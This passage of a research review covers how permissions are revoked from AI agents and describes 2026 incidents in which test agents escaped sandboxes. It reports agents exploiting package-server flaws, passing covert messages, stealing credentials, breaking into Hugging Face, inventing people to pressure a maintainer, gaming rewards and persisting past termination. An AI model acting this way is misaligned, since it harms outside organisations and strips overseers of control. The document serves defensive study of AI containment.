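Overly broad conditions also block harmless work. In the LangChain tests, an approval covered the whole ticket, so editing a field unrelated to the agent's change caused refusals. In another test, conditions limited to the facts that mattered allowed all nine harmless cases, while conditions covering the whole service blocked all nine. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter for each kind of change.

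### Facts and routes outside the check

Leaving out a fact that does matter is more dangerous. Shu ran the mechanism on an outside set of 2,560 attacks, and 25% of the invalid changes got through. Most of these depended on facts that the mechanism didn't record, such as where the data came from. Shu also built a version of a rival design, which let through about 45%. Santos-Grueiro treats that version as a third-party copy of commit-time authorization and objects that it used a different policy and a different final check. The objection is fair, but it also implies that the protection is only as good as the policy someone writes for it.

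The records that the check relies on must also be accurate. Santos-Grueiro made the component that looks up current facts report, falsely, that everything was up to date, and the first check then passed on all three systems.

Every write also has to go through the protected service. The Lean proofs assume this, and the OpenHands tests ensured it by keeping the official repository out of the agent's reach. An ordinary company may have older routes to the same server. If the test server still accepts the administrator's password left in the repository, the coding agent can publish without approval. Withdrawing the approval would then have no effect, so the company has to close those direct logins before it can rely on the check.

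## How is a permission revoked, and what keeps running afterwards?

Suppose the engineer calls off the bug fix. The engineer can cancel the task, end the agent's process, revoke its publishing token or wait for the token to expire. The patch may still reach the test server after any of these, because the agent may already have handed the job to another system.

| Action | What it achieves | What can continue |
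| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the task | The service running the task receives a request to stop | A tool call already under way, and work passed to other services |
| End the process | One program on one machine stops | Jobs, timers and sub-agents running elsewhere |
| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer treats the token as valid | Calls to servers that haven't learned of the change, credentials made from the token, and work that a service accepted earlier |
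| Let the token expire | Every server that checks the time refuses the token | Credentials with a later expiry, and work that a service accepted earlier |

### Cancelling a task

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that two common agent protocols, MCP and A2A, define cancellation as a request. When a service confirms a cancellation, it has accepted the request or tried to act on it, but the work may still be running.

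Khan, who found that approval pauses don't hold back parallel actions, also tested cancellation in agent frameworks. Each test cancelled a run while a tool was working in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. In all five Python frameworks, the caller saw the run end, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. In three of them, Khan also tried a version of the tool that Python could interrupt, and cancellation worked. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even with that kind of tool, because JavaScript can't interrupt this type of operation once it has started. Whether cancelling a run stops the tool can therefore depend on the tool's code, which the person cancelling usually can't see.

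Time limits varied just as much between frameworks. LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, and when Khan added one from outside, the action could still take effect after the caller received the timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't allow its time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns about the problem in advance.

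These tests used tiny programs with no language model, so they show what the frameworks allow, not how often it happens. The damage is also usually limited to the one action running when the engineer cancels.

### Revocations that reach only some servers

A revoked token can keep working on any server that has not received the revocation. Many systems put gateways between agents and tools, and each gateway keeps its own copy of the current permissions to avoid checking with the issuer on every call. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways to test what happens when a revocation is held up in transit.

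Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a signed revocation notice to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers stored the notice and confirmed receipt. A network rule then stopped one receiver from passing it on to its gateways.

In each of 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines, 112 of 225 calls went through after the revocation and changed files or database records. The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the four cut-off gateways, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often this fault occurs. Keycloak nevertheless recorded a successful delivery throughout. When the researchers removed the network rule, the gateways refused every call.

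Keycloak can also hold notices for a receiver to collect, but that wouldn't have fixed this failure, because Keycloak no longer treated the notice as pending once the receiver had confirmed it.

The same thing happened with a live agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. It worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and the test software ended the agent's session after the first tool call. When the notice reached the point of enforcement, the system refused all 31 later calls. When the notice reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes. The agent completed only 4 of 60 task runs, so the test is evidence that a stale permission lets calls and changes through, but not that an agent can do useful work without permission.

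Liu, Yu and Zhang recommend calling a revocation complete only after every gateway has sent a receipt and a separate check has found no forbidden changes during a set period. They tried different rules on eight staged cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Software that treated a stored notice as proof wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases, and software that waited for gateway receipts but didn't check for changes wrongly passed five of them.

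Expiry is a useful backstop here. A gateway that never receives the notice should still refuse a 5-minute token when its time runs out.

### What can carry authority onward

Even if every gateway refuses the token, work that the agent started earlier may not need it any more. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or use a permission. In the bug fix, the carriers could include:

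- **A queued job.** The agent has asked a publishing service to install the patch when a machine becomes free.
- **A timer or trigger.** The agent has scheduled a nightly installation, or set up a rule that publishes whenever a file changes.
- **A derived credential.** The agent has exchanged its token for another one with its own expiry time.
- **A reservation.** The test server has set aside a place for the patch and will accept it without checking the original token again.
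- **A retry.** A service failed to install the patch and will try again later.
- **A sub-agent.** A helper has its own process and credentials.

Permissions are particularly hard to revoke from sub-agents when an agent can narrow its token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, because the issuer has no list of who holds a copy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved, since there is no clear and immediate way to send a revocation to every agent further down. It suggests limiting the number of operations each agent can perform, to limit the harm done before a revocation arrives.

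An operator also has to decide which sub-agents should lose access. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate work to a document agent, which has a helper of its own. If the company withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation and cuts off everything below it, the billing work stops too. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose cutting off only the agents that lose their last source of authority:

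T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, e is the delegation that the company withdraws, and reach(G) is the set of agents that valid delegations connect to a trusted starting point. The backslash means "without". T is therefore the set of agents that lose their connection when the company withdraws e. In the example, T is empty because the document agent and its helper are still connected through the billing agent.

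The opposite mistake happens when a chain crosses into another company. If the scheduling agent were the only source of authority and the helper belonged to a supplier, T would include the helper, but software that checks only the first company's records would miss it.

Withdrawing several delegations one at a time can also fail. If the company withdraws both the scheduling and billing delegations, and its software calculates T for each against the original network, both results are empty and no agent loses access. The software has to remove both delegations before it looks for agents with no connection left.

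Shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers ran in LangGraph, so they are common enough for this to matter. The formula assumes that either delegation is enough by itself, so it doesn't suit a system where two parties must both approve. It is also the wrong rule for a compromised agent. If an attacker controls the document agent, the company should cut it off completely, even though the billing work will suffer.

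### A queued message that outlives the agent

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives a counterexample to the idea that enough successful stop actions add up to a complete stop. Two independent sources of authority support one remote worker. In the bug fix, they could be the engineer's approval and another team's approval, and the worker could be a publishing service that both teams use. The events then run as follows:

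1. Under the engineer's approval, the coding agent reserves a place on the test server and puts a message in a queue asking the worker to publish the patch.
2. The engineer cancels the task and receives confirmation.
3. The engineer revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. The worker takes the message from the queue, uses the reservation and publishes the patch.

Nothing has malfunctioned. The queue accepted the message before the engineer cancelled anything, and the worker can handle it without the agent's process or token. The three confirmations are accurate, but none concerns the queue.

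Shutting down the worker would stop the patch, but it would also stop the other team's jobs. Leaving the worker running isn't safe, because it could continue the engineer's cancelled job under a permission meant for the other team.

### Closing every route

The paper's remedy first stops new grants. A central ledger numbers each generation of a permission, and a shutdown marks the current generation as over. Nobody can then use that generation to issue, delegate or widen a permission. This step doesn't affect the message already in the queue.

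Every service that can make a protected change therefore installs a fence, a rule to refuse work that relies on the old generation. With a fence on the test server, the worker's attempt to publish at step 5 fails. The services can't all install their fences at the same time, so one may accept work after the shutdown begins. That work stands, but the service has to produce a receipt for each change it accepted. If the test server accepted the patch before its fence was in place, the engineer would at least learn from the receipt that the patch went out.

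The protocol must also account for messages in transit. Suppose one service finds its outgoing queue empty just before it sends a message, and another finds its incoming queue empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, but a job is still in transit between the services. To catch such cases, the protocol gives each message a unique number and requires exactly one recorded outcome for it: a known job accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

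The shared worker can continue the other team's jobs. It can keep running one of the engineer's jobs only if the other team's permission independently covers that exact job and the system approves it again.

The protocol ends with one of three results. It reports that the permission has stopped only if every listed service has supplied complete evidence. It reports that the permission hasn't stopped if it finds a live job, an unaccounted-for message or a change made after a fence. If there is no known live job but a service doesn't respond or its evidence conflicts, the protocol reports "unknown", however long it has waited.

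A positive answer means only that no new protected change can rely on the old permission. Changes that a service accepted before its fence remain in place, and processes may still be running under other permissions. The answer also depends on a complete list of services. If nobody listed an old trigger that publishes to the test server, for example, the protocol can't cover it.

Cooperation from outside services seems to be the hardest requirement to meet. If a service offers no way to inspect or block old work, the answer for that service will always be "unknown". A company whose agents use many such services might get that answer most of the time. It would still be better than a false confirmation, because the engineer would know which services to check by hand.

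### The 17-case test

The paper tests the protocol in 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker schedules a change before anyone intervenes, confirms the cancellation and then tries to make the change anyway.

| What the controller did | Late changes accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Cancelled only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled and stopped new grants | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled, stopped new grants and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

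In every case, the worker had already scheduled the change, so the fence accounts for the difference. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the shutdown. Other cases covered missing evidence, messages in transit and shared work.

All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide errors. But the suite tests a protocol rather than deployed agents. It ran on a local ledger without contacting any outside service, and the "changes" were harmless records, so it can't show whether a real queue or cloud provider could install the necessary fences, or how long a shutdown would take across dozens of them.

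### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A revocation notice works only if it arrives. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working unless a controller keeps renewing them, so no notice is needed. In the paper's motivating example, a coding agent launches 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens and then starts writing insecure code. The operator shuts down the coding agent, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

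Under Deochake's design, the parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat at regular intervals and sends it to its sub-agents. To use a server, a sub-agent must sign the server's random challenge together with a recent heartbeat. The server checks both signatures, the heartbeat's age, and whether the sub-agent belongs to this parent. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the server is cut off from the rest of the network.

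After the parent stops, its sub-agents can continue to authenticate for at most:

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat that a server will accept, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε allows for differences between clocks. Deochake recommends an interval of ten seconds and gives a worst case of 40 seconds. Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing those 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Against a 5-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

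In Deochake's tests with GPT-4o-mini agents, a shutdown reached 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy within the predicted time. The scheme made tool calls take 0.71% longer.

This also makes the controller a single point of failure. If it crashes or loses its network connection, the server can't distinguish this from a deliberate shutdown, so all 50 sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds, including any that are halfway through changing a database.

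Deochake suggests preparing some heartbeats in advance, allowing a grace period and sending heartbeats by several routes. According to the paper, these measures reduce wrongful refusals to 0.01% even when the network loses a great many messages. But a grace period also gives sub-agents the same extra time after a deliberate shutdown. A company could run a backup controller instead, but then an operator in a hurry has to remember to stop both.

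Heartbeats also don't help against a misbehaving controller until somebody notices the problem and shuts it down. A thief who copies the key that signs the heartbeats can keep producing them until every server receives an instruction to reject that key, which brings back the delivery problem. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware to make copying difficult. Heartbeats control only new attempts to authenticate, so they can't recall a job that a queue has already accepted.

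### The delay before somebody acts

All these methods start working after somebody decides to use them, and that decision can take much longer than the revocation.

Suppose an agent in a training run finds a gap in a network filter and starts sending queries to an outside service. An alert goes off after 15 minutes, and a reviewer picks it up three minutes later. The reviewer then has to find out what the agent is doing and get permission to end the run, and another two and a half hours pass before the agent stops.

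In this imagined case, the total delay is 168 minutes, and two and a half hours of it, nearly 90%, comes after a person has become involved. At 30 calls a minute, the agent could make 4,500 calls in that time. Better detection could shorten the delay by at most a quarter of an hour.

If software renewed the agent's 5-minute token automatically, it would do so about 30 times between the reviewer's first look and the end of the run. It would be better to refuse renewal while an alert is open. An agent that depended on the token would then lose access no later than 20 minutes after the incident began, even if the reviewer hadn't yet decided what to do. But the agent could still use any route that needs no credential, which may include a gap in a network filter. To close such a route, the alert would have to pause the agent or cut its network connection.

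Pausing an agent is easier to justify if it doesn't destroy anything. A reviewer who can suspend an agent and restore it ten minutes later has less reason to hesitate than one who must end an expensive training run. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate "suspended" and "retired" states for an agent's identity, so that revoking access doesn't also delete its records. They list possible triggers for revocation, including a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls, a detected injection, and a change to the agent's prompt or model. Software can detect some of these without waiting for a person.

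### Automatic revocation by decoy

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a system that revokes access without anyone's approval. A debugging page in a mock records service had originally leaked a real key, which Ghifiardi replaced with a decoy. Any client that used the decoy lost access for 15 minutes, even if it also held a valid key.

In one run with several attacking agents, the system cut off three of them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them a decoy key. Those times mostly measure how long the agents took to try the key, because the system acted when they first used it. It refused 58 later requests from the three agents, while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test, an attacker logged in to a decoy server, and the records service was refusing its requests within 303 milliseconds.

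Other decisions to revoke access are harder to automate. Software can easily recognise when an agent uses a decoy key, but a reviewer looking at a training run may have to work out what the agent is doing. Decoys also catch only agents that take them. In two early sessions, an attacking agent ignored every decoy because the real key was still on the debugging page.

Removing the real key, rather than adding a decoy, protected the records. In 60 sessions with a small model, the agent exported the protected records in all 20 sessions where the page leaked the real key, and in none where Ghifiardi closed the page or the page served a decoy. The decoy let the system identify and cut off the agent in 19 of 20 sessions, but it prevented no more thefts than closing the page did. All the tests used one invented service and small models, so larger models may respond differently to decoys.

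The system also cut off a legitimate agent, in a different run from the one with the 39-to-59-second times. That agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, chose the decoy key there and lost its access. A person with a working key would have little reason to do this, so the usual assumption that only intruders touch a decoy is weaker for AI agents.

Ghifiardi therefore favours narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block. If a legitimate agent is blocked by mistake, it loses only 15 minutes, which is tolerable in most jobs. But an attacker with a valid key can return when the block ends unless somebody has investigated by then.

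The company could use the same method for the bug fix by replacing the administrator's password in the repository with a decoy and suspending any agent that tries it. Removing the real password would protect the server, and an attempt to use the decoy would show that the agent had tried to exceed its permissions.

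## Have environment restrictions held against capable agents?

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their intended test environments at OpenAI, at Anthropic and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The weakness was different each time: a flaw in a channel the agents were allowed to use, a misconfiguration, and a limit nobody enforced.

| Where it happened | What the operators relied on | What was open | How somebody noticed | How long it lasted |
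| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal tests | No internet access, except through a server that supplied software packages | Flaws in the package server | The victim, Hugging Face, found the intrusion first | About 12 days in July, after earlier leaks from May |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular, an outside evaluation company | No internet access | Internet access, left on by mistake | Anthropic searched its old records | The earliest case went unnoticed from April to July |
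| AISI's tests | An expectation that agents would stay within the exercise | Internet access, switched on deliberately | A monitor flagged unusual traffic | Three to four days |

All three were cybersecurity tests, in which testers ask an agent to break into a practice target. The testers switch off the filters that would normally block such work so that they can measure everything the model can do. This leaves the sandbox as the main barrier between the agent and real targets.

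### The one permitted path at OpenAI

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them to the agents. The package proxy in the bug-fix example works the same way.

Some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache, but Artifactory became the agents' main route to the internet. It had internet access and flaws that let agents choose what it fetched, which made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The rule against direct internet access still worked, but it didn't cover a server that acted on the agents' requests.

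### Warning signs from May

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes weeks of warnings. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

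Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't access. It left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential, which let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

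The next warning came on 26 June, when agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it went down on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They put a rebuilt server online, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. According to OpenAI, incident response leaders still didn't recognise the significance of the message board.

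OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. The repairs had closed the known flaws, but agents could still connect to a complicated server that could connect to the internet.

The leaks also affected what the agents learned. The internal research model that drove most of the later attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available. Training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks in unintended ways. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and earned the reward.

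OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the model's training runs. A training environment with gaps in its restrictions can therefore do lasting damage even if nothing outside it is harmed, because the agent learns that looking for gaps is rewarded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might also hold solutions to their test tasks, so they tried to cheat by looking for them there. They had a strong reason to, since 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

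On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined exposed tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's software to extract the company's own credentials and run commands on its machines. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

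GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI's report doesn't give the total number of agents, but the clean-up suggests the scale. Responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to pass messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Hugging Face had its own environment restriction, a set of network protections around its source code. The agents got past it by stealing credentials for the company's private network and connecting a machine they controlled. Accepting requests only from an approved network gives little protection once an intruder can join it.

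Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and took control of the machine running one of their containers.

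On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. By then, nine days had passed since the first intrusion. OpenAI's report doesn't say when the 14 user tokens stopped working.

Replacing stolen tokens would not have been enough at OpenAI, because on 13 July agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens and could make new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key material in a readable part of the server and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI deleted the accounts, cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory, and later removed the server from that environment.

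Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

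### Tests that were online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The tests ran in Irregular's environments. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but access had been left on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The agents therefore didn't have to bypass any restriction to reach the internet, and they used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

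In the first case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never caused it to stop.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

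In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because this was its newest model, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because an agent that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every website it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behaviour, and that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept them off the internet.

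Nobody noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three cases by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't detected the activity.

OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, which notified the company on 29 July. Again, the testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. This closely resembles Anthropic's first case, so Irregular may have run the same faulty challenge for both companies. Meta's models also reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test in 2026, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the affected companies.

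Misconfigurations like these are the easiest of the three weaknesses to prevent, because someone can check for them before a test begins by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic already tests its own network rules this way, but this environment belonged to a supplier.

### AISI's live-internet tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

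No agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI relied only on an unwritten expectation that the agents would stay within the exercise and away from real targets. It hadn't told them to avoid acting on the open internet or deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't reliably show how often either model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors".

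In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. As with Artifactory, running agents in separate sandboxes didn't isolate them, because they could all write to the same outside service.

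The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. That monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test, and AISI has since started adding a monitor that is.

Some prompts contained an error that led agents to conclude they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The error can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in runs with correct instructions.

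A written rule might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's commercial coding product, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the rate under its lighter research setup. That is a large improvement for so little effort. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it didn't test the instructions separately from the software. Even a low rate also produces some attacks over enough runs.

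### What the restrictions still stopped

The restrictions did block some actions. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection because they didn't depend on the virtual machine. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July also slowed the agents. The agents regained internet access in less than two days, but they took a week to regain administrator rights on Artifactory, which required finding a new flaw.

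Limits on individual credentials also held in some cases. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained the credentials of a Hugging Face production machine and could read information about that machine, but the system blocked its attempts to list resources across the wider cluster and read the cluster's secrets. Agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal says they never broke through the isolation around it.

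A restriction can also make an agent easier to notice. AISI's agent used Tor to get around network restrictions at GitHub, and that unusual traffic set off the alert. At OpenAI, one server carried so much of the agents' activity that it broke down.

These delays and signals are useful only if someone acts on them. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI had two weeks to stop the tests before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which covers the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

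How long an agent works may matter as well. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger budget for reasoning. A cap on the work an agent can put into one task might therefore prevent some escapes. But hard tasks also made agents more likely to use the board, and they take more reasoning, so it isn't clear how much a cap would achieve by itself.

### Training without the internet

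Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. Code from high-risk workloads must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw shouldn't open a path to the internet.

OpenAI also removed live internet access from frontier training and built what it calls an offline world, a saved copy of part of the web where agents can practise browsing and using applications. After an agent found a way out of it on 20 September, OpenAI paused frontier training again.

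OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI had already cut the number of connected services, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access.

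The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate between isolated tasks. One agent changed the contents of a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and another measured how long the data took to load. This is the kind of covert channel Lampson described in 1973.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. OpenAI could therefore have had the flaw even if all its software was up to date.

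OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed frontier training on 1 October, without internet access. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI says its tests found no easy way for agents to have gotten online while hiding their activity from its monitors.

This claim is narrower than saying the agents found no way out. There could still be a hidden route that takes some effort to use, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. An easy route would be tolerable only if someone reacted quickly, and on 19 July the reaction took five and a half hours.

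Monitoring may also be unreliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

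OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI still relies heavily on sandboxes during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. As a model moves into wider use and gets more access, OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on other controls. The ban on live internet access therefore limits agents during training, but not once customers use them.

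The bug-fixing company could similarly copy the packages into the virtual machine before the agent starts, then remove the package proxy. The agent would still need to reach the host to publish its patch, so the host would become the most important thing to test.

### How typical are these cases?

News outlets rarely report on sandboxes that work, so a list of incidents makes containment look worse than it is. Anthropic's review partly corrects for this by including the total number of runs. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so this isn't the rate at which its restrictions failed.

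The published cases also leave out breaches that nobody has noticed. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, far more than the few victims in the detailed accounts.

The conditions were also unusual, since an agent fixing a bug isn't normally told to attack anything and its filters are on. But the first warning at OpenAI came from a spreadsheet task, so an agent may look for a way out of its environment during ordinary office work if it can't finish the job with what it has.

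A long record without escapes may also be weak evidence that a sandbox is strong, because the earlier models it held may never have seriously tried to leave. OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, whereas a newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another case from November, in which an internal model wrote its own networking code after the approved connection failed and probed cloud services in an attempt to reach the internet.

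OpenAI's deliberate attacks on its own containment are better evidence because they don't depend on which incidents become public. The attacking agents found weaknesses in nearly every service that remained connected, even though OpenAI had already spent months strengthening the environment. They had instructions to escape and a great deal of computing power, so the result is more informative about whether a capable agent could get out than about how often one would try.

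## Can a capable agent get round an expiry date?

An expiry check is hard to attack directly, because an agent would have to change the server's clock or forge a token. Forgery is possible, since OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. But a capable agent usually has easier options. It can act before the permission expires, leave something behind that acts afterwards, get the permission renewed, use access that nobody granted, or carry on as a new version of itself.

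### Acting before the grant ends

During the bug fix, the agent could wipe the test server in the first minute of a token that lasts 5 minutes. An agent that can read its expiry time can also put the harmful step first.

A faster agent can do more before its token expires. At 30 calls a minute, a 5-minute token allows 150 actions. If a newer agent makes 300 calls a minute, the same token allows 1,500, and the company would have to cut its lifetime to 30 seconds to get back to 150.

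A cap on calls limits a faster agent more simply than a permission that ends with the task. If the fix takes 60 calls, the old agent needs two minutes and the new one needs 12 seconds, so a permission that ends with the task automatically lasts less time for the new agent. A cap of 80 calls would work for both agents, because the fix takes 60 calls at any speed.

Neither limit stops an agent from doing harm using only the calls an honest agent would need. The company has to rely on narrow permissions, separate approval and backups for those actions. Expiry still helps against slow harm, such as copying a large database, because the agent or thief needs time to do it.

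### Leaving something behind

An agent can queue a job or set a timer that runs after its token has expired. The company can block such jobs by having every service refuse those that rely on the expired permission. That doesn't stop an agent from leaving text for other agents to read.

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up during a long task, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into these summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries.

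Other OpenAI agents left messages on a German wiki. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers found posts about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

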